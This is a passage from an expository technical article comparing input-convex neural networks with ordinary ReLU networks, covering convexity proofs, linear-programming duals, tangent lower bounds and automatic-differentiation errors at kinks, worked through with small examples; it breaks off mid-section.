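# Are convex-by-construction neural networks easier to interpret and verify than ordinary ReLU networks?

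## What is a convex-by-construction network?

A convex-by-construction neural network is one whose design forces its output to be a convex function of some or all of its inputs, whatever the training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. *Input Convex Neural Networks* (Amos, Xu and Kolter, 2017) introduced the design that most later work follows, the input-convex neural network (ICNN). An ICNN restricts the signs of some weights but keeps most of the rest of an ordinary network's design.

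Engineers often train these networks on data to score plans, with lower scores for better ones. An optimiser then searches for the plan with the lowest score, and convexity keeps that search manageable. In *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic*, for example, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate the risk of a lane change, and a planner weighs that estimate against comfort and speed. Some researchers also say that convex networks are transparent in some sense. In *Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks*, Liu, Hu and Peng (2026) recover a network's slopes from its internal structure. They contrast this with automatic differentiation, the standard software procedure for computing derivatives, which returns only one slope even at inputs where several are valid.

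### Convex functions and ordinary ReLU networks

A function h is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. In symbols, for all inputs a and b and every λ between 0 and 1,

h(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λh(a) + (1 − λ)h(b).

An affine function (a linear function plus a constant) meets this condition with equality. Affine functions are the only ones that stay convex when multiplied by −1, and much of the ICNN design depends on this fact.

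The natural comparison is the ordinary ReLU network, where ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the operation max(0, t). *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which the network alternates affine maps with ReLU, applied entry by entry, and the weights may have any sign. Each hidden unit is "on" when its argument is positive and "off" otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network is one affine function. The input space therefore splits into finitely many regions, or pieces, each with its own slope (a vector if there are several inputs), and the slope jumps at the kinks where pieces meet.

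Conversely, any continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces can be computed by a ReLU network, and Brunck and colleagues proved that two hidden layers are always enough. So an ordinary ReLU network can have dips and bumps anywhere.

### The input-convex recursion

An ICNN with L hidden layers takes an input x, starts from z_0 = 0, and computes, for k = 0, …, L − 1,

z_{k+1} = ReLU(U_k z_k + W_k x + b_k),

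with output

F(x) = cᵀz_L + vᵀx + β.

Here z_k holds the values of the hidden units in layer k. The matrix U_k carries them to the next layer, W_k brings the original input directly into that layer, and b_k and β are constants. The only restriction is that no entry of U_k or c can be negative.

That is enough for convexity, and the proof needs two rules. One is that a sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is convex, and remains so after adding any affine function. The other concerns composition: if h is convex and φ is both convex and nondecreasing, then φ(h) is convex, because

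φ(h(λa + (1 − λ)b)) ≤ φ(λh(a) + (1 − λ)h(b)) ≤ λφ(h(a)) + (1 − λ)φ(h(b)).

The first inequality holds because h is convex and φ never decreases, and the second holds because φ is convex. ReLU is convex and never decreases.

*Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* (Park and Kim, 2026) shows layer by layer that the network is convex. The entries of z_0 are constant, hence convex. If every entry of z_k is a convex function of x, then each entry of U_k z_k + W_k x + b_k is a nonnegative weighted sum of convex functions plus an affine function, so it is convex, and applying ReLU keeps it convex. The output has the same form before ReLU, so it is convex too.

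The proof of convexity doesn't depend on data, so the guarantee holds before training, after training, and at inputs far from any training example. A weaker approach is to train an ordinary network with a penalty for violating convexity. Park and Kim found that such penalties can remove many of the violations at sampled points, but the penalties don't guarantee convexity between those points.

A single negative hidden weight can make a network non-convex. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) has two, and its graph is a tent that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The peak lies above the line joining the two ends, so the function is not convex. The sign rule is sufficient for convexity but not necessary. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025), in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, describe a convex network with a negative hidden weight that no ICNN with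 the same layer sizes can reproduce.

Any convex, nondecreasing activation can replace ReLU. *Input Convex Neural Network as a Surrogate in Stability-Constrained Optimization* (2026) points out that the first layer's activation only needs to be convex, because its input is affine and a convex function of an affine function is convex. The output can also include other convex terms. *SOC-ICNN* (2026) adds squares and norms of affine functions, which give the network curvature that a pure ReLU network lacks.

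### Why the input connects to every layer

Ordinary networks don't need the matrices W_1, W_2 and so on, because a hidden layer can copy a number forward as x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). That copy needs a weight of −1 after the ReLU, which the sign rule forbids, so Amos and colleagues added direct "passthrough" connections from the input to the deeper layers.

The entries of c and z_L are all nonnegative, so cᵀz_L + β is never less than β. Without the term vᵀx, an ICNN therefore could not compute even F(x) = x for all real x.

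These direct weights can have any sign because W_k x is affine either way, but this applies only when x is the raw input. In the lane-change model, the planned trajectory and its duration first pass through smaller convex networks, whose outputs feed a final network. A negative weight on those outputs would turn a convex quantity into a concave one. Yang and colleagues therefore removed the direct connections from the final network, so that every weight after the smaller networks stays nonnegative.

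*On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the free signs matter by studying networks whose input weights must also be nonnegative. Such networks cannot even approximate max{x₁, x₂} on the unit square, because their average error stays above a fixed positive constant however large they are. When every coordinate of the input grows, the slopes of such a network cannot decrease. But the slope of the maximum is (1, 0) at the point (0.5, 0.2) and (0, 1) at (0.6, 0.9), so its first coordinate falls although both inputs rose. An ICNN needs only one hidden unit to compute the same function, since max{x₁, x₂} = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

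Park and Kim extend this identity to the maximum of any m affine functions. Their network computes a running maximum using m − 1 layers of one unit each. Every weight between hidden units equals 1, and the direct connections hold the remaining weights.

*Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) reports that, with suitable starting weights, ICNNs train efficiently without any direct connections. This is consistent with the argument about F(x) = x, which concerns all real x. On a bounded range, a ReLU can pass x forward if the network first adds a large constant M, because ReLU(x + M) equals x + M whenever x ≥ −M.

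### Convex in some inputs only

Often only some inputs are open to choice. A planner can choose the path of its own car, but not what the surrounding traffic did a moment ago. The partially input-convex network separates the decision inputs x, in which it must be convex, from the context y, in which it may do anything. It runs two paths side by side. The context path is an ordinary network with any activation σ:

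u_{k+1} = σ(V_k u_k + a_k), u_0 = y.

The decision path takes in the context at every layer:

z_{k+1} = ReLU(U_k(z_k ∘ p_k) + W_k(x ∘ q_k) + r_k).

The symbol ∘ means entrywise multiplication. The vectors q_k and r_k are affine functions of u_k with no sign restriction. The gate p_k is also computed from u_k, but it passes through a ReLU, so it is never negative.

When y is fixed, all the gates are constants. Multiplying the columns of U_k by these nonnegative constants leaves its entries nonnegative, so the network is an ICNN in x and hence convex in x. Yang and colleagues therefore run the context path once per planning problem and pass only its results to the optimiser. Their context consists of vehicle lengths and three seconds of recorded motion for four vehicles.

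They also tried a simpler version that drops p_k and q_k, so the context enters only through the added term r_k. The context can then move the kinks, but the slopes always come from a finite list fixed by the weights. The gated version, which lets the slopes vary with the context, predicted both of their safety measures more accurately. On one, it explained 95.0 per cent of the variance in the test data, against 94.1 per cent for the simpler version.

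Amos and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that a k-layer partially convex network can represent any k-layer fully convex network and any k-layer feedforward network. Setting the context weights to zero and the gates to one gives the fully convex case. The feedforward case uses an ordinary network N as the context path and switches off everything on the decision path except the last direct connection. The output is then N(y)ᵀx, which is linear in x and as complicated in y as N is. If N has a single output, setting x = 1 returns N itself.

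This generality helps accuracy but reduces transparency, because the context path of a partially convex network can contain an arbitrary ordinary network. Any benefit of convexity therefore applies only to the decision inputs, with the context held fixed.

### Two small examples

Take the convex function

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) − 1).

The function f is an ICNN with two hidden layers. The first-layer weights are 1 and −1, and the hidden-to-hidden weights are 1 and 2. The negative weight is allowed because it acts on the input. The inner sum is x − 1 for positive x and −2x − 1 for negative x, so f(x) = max{0, x − 1, −2x − 1}.

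The ordinary network for comparison has one hidden layer:

g(x) = |x| − 1.5·ReLU(x − 1) + 1.5·ReLU(x − 2),

where |x| stands for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

| Function | Inputs | Formula | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | x ≤ −0.5 | −2x − 1 | −2 |
| f | −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f | x ≥ 1 | x − 1 | 1 |
| g | x ≤ 0 | −x | −1 |
| g | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | 1 |
| g | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 1.5 − 0.5x | −0.5 |
| g | x ≥ 2 | x − 1.5 | 1 |

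The slopes of f only increase from left to right, and f equals its minimum value, 0, everywhere from x = −0.5 to x = 1. The slopes of g increase, decrease and increase again. It has a global minimum of 0 at x = 0, a peak of 1 at x = 1 and a local minimum of 0.5 at x = 2. The line from (0, 0) to (2, 0.5) has height 0.25 at x = 1, which is below the peak, so g is not convex.

The function g is not convex because one of its ReLUs has a negative weight. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) gives the classical hinge formula, which writes any one-dimensional piecewise affine function as an affine function plus one ReLU per kink, each multiplied by the change of slope there. For g this gives −x + 2·ReLU(x) − 1.5·ReLU(x − 1) + 1.5·ReLU(x − 2). A function of one input is convex exactly when none of these changes is negative, but the slope of g changes by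 −1.5 at x = 1. The test is similar for several inputs. Gagneux and colleagues prove that a piecewise affine function is convex if and only if its slope in the direction of crossing never decreases from one piece to a neighbouring one.

The table lists the pieces of the functions, which need not match where units switch inside a network. At x = 0 both first-layer units of f switch, but f has no kink there because the outer unit is off. The weights are not unique either. Park and Kim's running maximum gives another ICNN for f: z₁ = ReLU(3x), then f(x) = ReLU(z₁ − 2x − 1), where the −2x term is a direct connection from the input to the second layer. A reader who inspects only the weights would see two rather different networks, even though both compute the same function and so have the same slopes.

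### Convex in the inputs, not in the weights

In machine learning, "convex" often describes the training problem, in which the weights vary and the data stay fixed. Amos and colleagues chose the name "input convex" to avoid confusion with this meaning, and they note that training their networks remains a nonconvex problem. For example, suppose the network c·ReLU(wx), with c ≥ 0, is trained to output 1 at x = 1 under squared error. The weights (c, w) = (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both fit perfectly, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) gives an output of about 1.56 and an error of about 0.32. If the error were convex in the weights, it would be zero at the midpoint too.

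The sign rule adds only a small step to training. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) describes two common methods. One sets any negative restricted weights to zero after every update. The other writes each restricted weight as a square or an exponential, which cannot be negative.

*Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, by Zeger and Pilanci, surveys a separate line of research that does make training convex. Its main example is a network with one hidden ReLU layer, trained with squared error and a penalty on large weights. For a fixed data set, each hidden unit is on for some examples and off for the others, and only finitely many such patterns exist. Within one pattern, the unit's output is linear in its weights. Assigning separate weight vectors to each pattern turns training into a convex problem with the same optimal value, provided the network has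 enough hidden units. The computation needed grows polynomially with the number of examples but exponentially with the input dimension.

Convex training finds the best weights for an ordinary network, which need not be convex in x. For example, the function g, which has a bump, belongs to the class this method trains. An ICNN constrains the shape of the function, but finding its weights is as hard as before.

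### What "interpret" and "verify" mean

Convexity bears on one narrow sense of interpreting a network, which is reading true statements about the function it computes from the network itself. One such statement is "At x = 1.5 the slope of g is −0.5." The broader statement "Raising x lowers g" is false between 0 and 1 and beyond 2. What matters here is how widely a statement read at one input applies to other inputs.

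Authors use the label "white-box" for different things. Yang and colleagues call a method white-box if it writes every layer of a trained network into an optimisation problem as explicit constraints. In their terms, a black-box method only runs the network, and a gray-box method also uses its derivatives. Liu and colleagues use the term to mean that the network's structure yields all its valid slopes at a point. Neither usage implies that a person can understand the network by looking at it.

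Verifying a network means proving that a property holds for a whole set of inputs, such as "the output never exceeds 1 when x lies between 0 and 2". Both f and g have this property. We can prove it for f by evaluating only the endpoints, f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 1, because f is convex and its graph therefore stays at or below the line between those points. Evaluating g at the same inputs gives 0 and 0.5, but g is not convex, so these values don't limit its output in between, where it rises to 1.

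## What does a slope of a convex network tell you?

A network's slope at an input is how fast its output changes when the input changes slightly. Automatic differentiation returns a slope for any ReLU network. In a convex network, that slope also sets a lower limit on the output at every other input.

### Slopes in an ordinary ReLU network

An ordinary ReLU network is affine on each piece, so inside a piece its slope is exact. At x = 1.5, the function g has value 0.75 and slope −0.5, which gives the tangent line

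0.75 − 0.5(x − 1.5) = 1.5 − 0.5x.

The line and g agree from x = 1 to x = 2, a range you can find from the hidden units. At x = 1.5, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) are on, while ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x − 2) are off, and this pattern holds exactly when x is between 1 and 2. In a larger network, each unit's on or off state adds an inequality on the input, and the network has the same slope at every input that satisfies them all. With thousands of units, the set of these inputs can be very small.

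Outside the piece, the line can be too high or too low. At x = 0 it gives 1.5, but g is 0. At x = 4 it gives −0.5, but g is 2.5. Neither error can be detected from the slope alone. TTIC's *Lecture 1*, a set of university notes on optimisation, explains that a derivative at one point reveals very little about the rest of a function unless the function has further structure. Convexity is one such structure.

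### From a local slope to a global bound

The convex function f has value 1 and slope 1 at x = 2, so its tangent there is the line y = x − 1. The table compares both functions with their tangents.

| x | g(x) | Tangent to g at 1.5 | f(x) | Tangent to f at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | −3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 3 |

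The tangent to f never rises above f, and this follows from the definition of convexity. Let h be a convex piecewise affine function with slope s at a point x inside a piece, and let x′ be any other input. Move a fraction λ of the way from x to x′. Convexity gives

h(x + λ(x′ − x)) ≤ (1 − λ)h(x) + λh(x′).

If λ is small enough, the moved point is still in the same piece as x, so the left side equals h(x) + λsᵀ(x′ − x). Subtracting h(x) from both sides and dividing by λ leaves

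h(x′) ≥ h(x) + sᵀ(x′ − x).

The course notes *convex optimization* call this inequality "perhaps the most important property of convex functions". It holds for every x′ and requires only the value and slope at x.

For f at x = 2, the inequality means raising x by any amount t raises f by at least t, and lowering x by t lowers f by at most t. With several inputs, one slope can rule out half of the input space. Suppose a plan with two adjustable numbers has score 3 and slope (2, −1), where lower scores are better. Any plan that changes the two numbers by d₁ and d₂ scores at least 3 + 2d₁ − d₂. So no plan with 2d₁ ≥ d₂ can beat the current one, and a planner can discard them without running the network. The same reasoning fails for g, whose slope at x = 1.5 is negative. It would rule out everything to the left, including the global minimum at x = 0.

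Amos and colleagues build an optimiser on this property. It collects tangents at the inputs it has already tried, finds the input at which the highest of these tangents is lowest, and tries that input next. For f, suppose it has tried x = 2 and x = −1, where the tangents are x − 1 and −2x − 1. The higher of the two lines is lowest at x = 0, with value −1, so f cannot fall below −1 anywhere. The optimiser then evaluates f(0) = 0, so the minimum lies between −1 and 0. The tangent at x = 0 is flat, which raises the lower limit to 0, so the minimum is 0. At every step, a user can compare the lowest value found so far with the lower limit to see how far that value could be from the minimum.

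A slope of a partially input-convex network gives a bound only for the context in which it was computed, so the lane-change planner has to compute new slopes for each traffic situation.

### The forward pass as a linear program

The definition of convexity proves the bound without showing how the weights produce the slope. For an ICNN, linear programming supplies that link. A linear program (LP) minimises a linear function under linear inequalities, and Amos and colleagues showed how to write an ICNN in this form. Hold x fixed, treat the hidden values as unknowns, and replace each ReLU equation with two inequalities:

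minimise cᵀz_L + vᵀx + β

subject to z_{k+1} ≥ U_k z_k + W_k x + b_k and z_{k+1} ≥ 0, for k = 0, …, L − 1.

A unit's ordinary value is the smallest number that satisfies both of its inequalities, given the values in the layer before it. *SOC-ICNN* proves by induction that these ordinary values solve the whole program. Any other values that satisfy the inequalities are at least as large in the first layer. The weights in U_1 are nonnegative, so larger first-layer values cannot lower the minimum allowed in the second layer, and the same holds in every later layer. The output weights c are also nonnegative, so the ordinary values give the lowest total.

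This argument fails when a weight after a ReLU is negative. The function g subtracts 1.5 times the unit ReLU(x − 1). In the LP, that unit becomes an unknown r with r ≥ x − 1 and r ≥ 0, so r can grow without limit. Increasing r always lowers the objective, so the LP has no minimum, even though g is never negative.

*SOC-ICNN* also compares the ordinary forward pass with an external solver on 150 random networks, each with 100 inputs and six layers of 256 units, plus a few squared and norm terms. The results agreed to about 6 × 10⁻⁷ on average. The forward pass took about 6 milliseconds and the solver about 25, so there is no reason to evaluate a network by solving its LP. The LP is useful because it has a dual, a second optimisation problem that gives the best lower bound on the first problem's optimal value.

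### Reading the slope layer by layer

The dual attaches a nonnegative number, called a dual multiplier, to every hidden unit. Let ν_k hold the multipliers for layer k. They must satisfy, entry by entry,

0 ≤ ν_L ≤ c, and 0 ≤ ν_k ≤ U_kᵀν_{k+1} for k = L − 1, …, 1.

The later layers therefore set an upper limit, or cap, on each multiplier. Any multipliers within their caps give a lower bound on the output, through a chain that starts at the last layer:

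cᵀz_L ≥ ν_Lᵀz_L

≥ ν_Lᵀ(U_{L−1}z_{L−1} + W_{L−1}x + b_{L−1})

≥ ν_{L−1}ᵀz_{L−1} + ν_Lᵀ(W_{L−1}x + b_{L−1}).

The first step holds because ν_L is at most c and z_L is nonnegative. The second uses the inequality that the LP places on z_L, and the third uses the cap on ν_{L−1}. Repeating the last two steps down to z_0 = 0 gives

F(x) ≥ vᵀx + β + Σ ν_kᵀ(W_{k−1}x + b_{k−1}),

where the sum runs over layers k = 1 to L. The right side is an affine function of x with slope

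s = v + Σ W_{k−1}ᵀν_k.

The caps depend on the weights and on later multipliers but not on x, so one choice of multipliers gives a plane that lies on or below the network's output at every input.

Most choices give a plane that lies below the network without touching it. To make the plane touch at a chosen x, every step in the chain must be an equality there. Replacing a cap with the multiplier loses nothing if the two are equal at every unit with a positive value. Replacing a unit's value with its argument loses nothing if the multiplier is zero at every unit with a negative argument. This gives a rule that works backwards from the output:

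- If a unit is inactive (its argument is negative), its multiplier is 0.
- If a unit is active (its argument is positive), its multiplier equals its cap. The cap is the unit's entry in c for the last layer and its entry in U_kᵀν_{k+1} for an earlier layer.

Liu and colleagues prove that these conditions identify the optimal multipliers exactly. If a unit's argument is zero, its multiplier can be anything between 0 and its cap, so a network can have several valid slopes at a kink.

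For f at x = 2, the rule gives the following values, starting from the outer unit.

| Unit | Argument | Cap | Multiplier | Weight on x | Share of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x) | 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(−x) | −2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The slope is 1. The constant term is the outer unit's constant, −1, times its multiplier, so the plane is the line x − 1, as before. The LP requires the output to be at least ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) − 1. Since ReLU(x) is at least x and 2·ReLU(−x) is at least 0, the output is at least x − 1 for every x.

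This arithmetic is the same as backpropagation. Away from kinks, a unit's multiplier is the derivative of the output with respect to that unit's argument. Liu and colleagues compared the slopes from their formulas with those from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and found a mean difference of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. So the user of a convex network gets the slope that backpropagation gives, along with a proof that this slope bounds the output everywhere. For g, backpropagation assigns −1.5 to the unit ReLU(x − 1) at x = 1.5. Dual multipliers are never negative, so −1.5 cannot be one, and the chain of inequalities fails at its first step.

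The rule extends to the two variations described earlier. In a partially convex network with a fixed context, the gates p_k and q_k rescale the weights. The cap on ν_k becomes p_k ∘ (U_kᵀν_{k+1}), and layer k + 1 contributes q_k ∘ (W_kᵀν_{k+1}) to the slope. If the network also contains squares or norms of affine functions, each such term has its own multiplier. For example, the term (α/2)‖Bx + e‖² has the multiplier α(Bx + e) and adds αBᵀ(Bx + e) to the slope. In both variations, the slope still defines a plane that touches the network at x and lies on or below it elsewhere.

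### How much the multipliers explain

The multipliers split the slope into one share per unit. Because the multipliers are never negative, the sign of a unit's share depends only on its direct weight on the input. In an ordinary network, the sign also depends on all the weights between that unit and the output, so a unit can raise the output at one input and lower it at another.

These shares still depend on the particular network, not just on the function it computes. The other network for f computes z₁ = ReLU(3x) and then ReLU(z₁ − 2x − 1). At x = 2 both of its units are on, so both multipliers are 1 and the slope is 3 − 2 = 1. The first network gets the same slope from a single unit with a share of 1. An explanation such as "this unit accounts for most of the slope" can therefore change when someone rebuilds the same function with different weights.

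The tangent bound requires only convexity, so it also holds for the network of Gagneux and colleagues that is convex despite a negative hidden weight. The proof by multipliers does not apply to such a network, so a user would have to establish its convexity in some other way before trusting the bound.

### The network as a maximum of affine functions

Because the limits on the multipliers don't depend on x, the dual also describes the whole function at once. The allowed multipliers form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, and for each x the output is the largest value of a linear function over that region. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and a polytope has finitely many corners. Each corner fixes one affine function of x, so the network equals the maximum of a finite list:

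F(x) = max{a₁ᵀx + d₁, …, a_Nᵀx + d_N}.

For f, the outer multiplier lies between 0 and 1, and the other two lie between 0 and its value. The resulting polytope is a pyramid whose five corners give the functions 0, −1, x − 1, −2x − 1 and −x − 1. The second and fifth are never the largest alone, so we can drop them and get f(x) = max{0, x − 1, −2x − 1}. This formula is readable and describes f completely. Each of the three functions is a lower bound on f, and the largest at any input is the output.

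For larger networks, the list of affine functions is usually far too long to read. *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* (Chen, Shi and Zhang, 2018) argues that a maximum of K affine functions needs only about K ReLU units, but a single layer of K units can need as many as 2ᴷ affine functions. The 2ᴷ figure is a worst case because it counts every combination of units being on or off, including combinations that no input produces. With one input, for example, a layer of K units has at most K + 1 pieces.

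The worst case occurs in simple functions such as |x₁| + … + |x_d|. An ICNN can compute this sum with one hidden unit per input, because |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x. Each combination of input signs gives a different slope, with every entry equal to 1 or −1, so the function has 2ᵈ pieces. With 20 inputs, the network has 20 hidden units, but writing the function out as a maximum takes 1,048,576 terms.

Hertrich and Loho (2024), in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, explain the mismatch geometrically. The slopes of this function are the corners of a d-dimensional cube. A cube has 2ᵈ corners but only 2d flat sides, so describing it by its sides takes far less space than listing its corners. They prove that an ICNN always yields a compact LP, even when the function has a huge number of slopes. For ReLU units, the LP needs about two inequalities per unit, or 40 for the 20-input example.

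Keeping only a few entries doesn't solve the problem in general. Park and Kim approximate convex functions of d inputs by a maximum of m affine functions, counting errors in both values and slopes. For the hardest functions in their class, the best approximation has an error proportional to m^(−1/d). With ten inputs, halving that error takes about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many entries. *SOC-ICNN* gives a related result for values alone. If the target curves upwards at some minimum rate everywhere, the number of entries needed for error ε grows at least as fast as ε^(−d/2). With ten inputs, halving the error multiplies this lower bound by 32. A pure ReLU network that follows a curved function closely must therefore have many affine pieces, even if its weights fit in a small file.

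A user rarely needs the full list, though. The multiplier rule finds the entry that applies at a given input without searching the others. Tangents at a few chosen inputs also give a valid summary. Their maximum equals the network's output at those inputs and never exceeds it elsewhere, but it may be far too low in regions where the user took no tangents.

### What a slope leaves out

The tangent to f at x = 2 is a lower bound on f, but it can be a poor estimate of f's value. At x = −3, the tangent is −4, while f is 5. The tangent also gives no upper bound on the output. To find how far the tangent remains exact, a user still has to check where the units switch, as in an ordinary network.

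An input can matter even if its slope is zero at one point. The slope of f at x = 0 is zero, yet moving x to −3 raises f to 5. In a network with several inputs, a zero entry in the slope means that changing that input alone cannot lower the output below its current value. Someone who ranks inputs by slope size at one point could easily overlook an input that matters a great deal elsewhere.

The bound also concerns only the trained network. Suppose the real cost follows g, which is not convex, and a convex network learns the highest convex function that stays on or below g. Between x = 0 and x = 2, that function is a straight line from 0 to 0.5, so its slope is 0.25. At x = 1.5, however, the real cost is falling at a rate of 0.5. The slope is correct for the network, and its bound holds for the network everywhere, but someone who decreased x slightly from 1.5 to follow the network's slope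 downward would raise the real cost.

Even a network that fits its data well may have learned a correlation rather than a causal effect. In recorded lane changes, for example, drivers might take longer when traffic is dense, and dense traffic might also make the lane change riskier. A network without a good measure of density could then assign higher risk to longer lane changes. Its slope would correctly describe how the estimated risk changes with duration, but hurrying would not necessarily make a driver safer.

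A schedule can be optimal for a learned cost and still perform badly in practice, as Liu and colleagues found in an experiment on battery scheduling. They trained convex networks on Swedish electricity data to estimate the cost of running a battery for a day, then chose the schedule with the lowest estimate. Their method certified 99.1 per cent of 1,089 schedules as optimal for the learned cost. They also measured regret, the amount by which a schedule's real cost exceeded that of a schedule made with perfect foresight. Average regret was 2.17 for the networks' schedules, compared with 1.16 for leaving the battery idle and 0.005 for using a conventional cost formula with forecasts. They attribute most of the regret to errors in the learned cost.

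## Where does automatic differentiation fall short?

Automatic differentiation returns the exact slope of any ReLU network at an input where no unit's argument is exactly zero. If an argument is zero, the software has to pick a derivative for that unit. In an ordinary network, the resulting slope can be wrong, even where the function has no kink. In an input-convex network, the result is always a supporting slope, but at a kink it is one of several, and the others can matter.

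### What the software does at a kink

Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to a program one elementary operation at a time. The derivative of ReLU(t) is 0 for negative t and 1 for positive t. At t = 0 every number from 0 to 1 is a supporting slope, so the software needs a convention. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues note in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) that TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all use 0.

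According to PyTorch's documentation page *Autograd mechanics*, if an elementary operation is convex and has several supporting slopes at a point, PyTorch uses the one closest to zero. PyTorch applies this rule to each operation separately, then combines the results with the chain rule. The result need not be the whole network's supporting slope closest to zero, and it may not be a supporting slope at all.

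### Wrong slopes in ordinary networks

Automatic differentiation can report the wrong slope where the input to a ReLU is zero. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But at x = 0 both ReLUs have an input of zero, and the software takes both derivatives as 0, so it reports a slope of 0. Kakade and Lee (2018) give this example in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, along with 10x − 9(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), which also equals x but has a reported slope of 10 at x = 0.

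Changing the value assigned to ReLU's derivative at zero doesn't solve the problem. A value of ½ gives the right answer for both programs, but ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, and with a value of s, its reported slope at zero is s² + s. That equals the correct slope of 1 only when s is about 0.618, which gives wrong answers for the other two programs.

The error can be arbitrarily large. The program x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always outputs 0, but automatic differentiation gives it a slope of 1 at x = 0. Adding r copies of it to another program leaves that program's output unchanged but shifts the computed slope at 0 by r. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2020) uses this construction to show that rewriting a program can produce any computed slope at any chosen input.

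These errors arise because kinks can cancel. At x = 0 the slope of ReLU(x) jumps up by 1 and the slope of −ReLU(−x) drops by 1, so their sum has no kink. Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to each unit separately, so it doesn't account for the cancellation.

The reported slope can also be wrong where a kink really exists. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) gives the example ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x). Its slope is ½ to the left of zero and 1 to the right, but the software reports a slope of 0 at 0. Because the function is convex, a user might treat the reported slope as a bound and conclude that the output never falls below 0, but at x = −1 the output is −½. An ICNN for the same function is ½x + ½ReLU(x), whose reported slope at 0 is ½, a true supporting slope. To guarantee a valid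 bound, the program must follow the sign rule as well as compute a convex function.

Training suffers less from these errors. Lee and colleagues prove that if every unit has its own adjustable constant, automatic differentiation gives the correct derivative with respect to the weights and constants wherever one exists. Adjusting one unit's constant moves only that unit's kink, so kinks don't cancel in the same way. The theorem doesn't cover slopes with respect to the inputs, which a user reads to understand the trained function. For example, ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(−x + b₂) has a constant for each unit, but when both constants are 0, automatic differentiation still gives the wrong slope in x at x = 0.

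### Why the sign rule prevents these errors

In an ICNN, the usual convention gives a multiplier of 0 to every unit whose argument is zero. The multiplier rule always allows this, so the reported slope is a supporting slope. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting multipliers are the smallest allowed at every unit simultaneously. Setting the ReLU's derivative at zero to any other value between 0 and 1 would also give a supporting slope, because the multiplier would be that fraction of the cap.

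Kinks cannot cancel in an ICNN, because each ReLU can only bend the graph upwards and the later weights are never negative.

This guarantee depends on how the programmer writes the network. Someone who codes the direct term x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) breaks the sign rule and can get a wrong slope. A norm coded as the square root of a sum of squares also fails at zero, where automatic differentiation multiplies an infinite derivative by zero and gets an undefined result.

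Suppose a partially convex network is convex in the planned path but not in the surrounding traffic. A single backpropagation call can then return a valid subgradient for the path and a wrong derivative for the traffic, because the layers that process the traffic form an ordinary network.

### When a true slope misleads

Liu and colleagues illustrate the remaining problem with max{x, −2x}, which has its minimum at x = 0. Its slope is −2 on the left and 1 on the right, so the slope set at 0 consists of every number from −2 to 1. The set contains 0, which proves that x = 0 is optimal. But automatic differentiation returns only one member of the set, which depends on how the programmer wrote the network. The three networks below are all ICNNs that compute this function.

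| Network | Reported slope at 0 | Move it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) | 0 | None |
| x + ReLU(−3x) | 1 | Decrease x |
| ReLU(3x) − 2x | −2 | Increase x |

Only the first network's reported slope reveals the minimum. With x + ReLU(−3x), a user who follows the slope left from 0 by 0.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.2. The slope of 1 still gives a correct lower bound, since the output is never below x. That bound allows negative outputs to the left of 0 but doesn't show that any exist.

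In general, a single slope s gives only a lower bound, sᵀd, on the rate at which the output changes in a direction d. The exact rate is the largest value of gᵀd over all slopes g in the set. For a move to the left from 0, where d = −1, the slope 1 gives a lower bound of −1, while the slope −2 gives the exact rate, 2.

PyTorch chooses the smallest slope for each ReLU separately, not for the network as a whole, so this rule doesn't help here. To get a slope of 0 at x = 0 for x + ReLU(−3x), the software would have to set the derivative of that ReLU to ⅓. For ReLU(3x) − 2x, it would need ⅔.

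An incomplete answer can also mislead someone who only wants to understand the function. Just to the right of x = 1, f rises at a rate of 1, but the reported slope at x = 1 is 0, which suggests that a small increase in x has no effect.

### Recovering the whole slope set

Liu and colleagues recover every slope by keeping all the allowed multipliers instead of choosing one. They still work backwards from the output, but a unit whose argument is zero keeps the whole interval of multipliers from 0 to its cap. Adding up the weighted multipliers for every allowed combination gives exactly the slope set.

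For f at x = 1, the outer unit's argument is ReLU(1) + 2·ReLU(−1) − 1 = 0, and its cap is 1.

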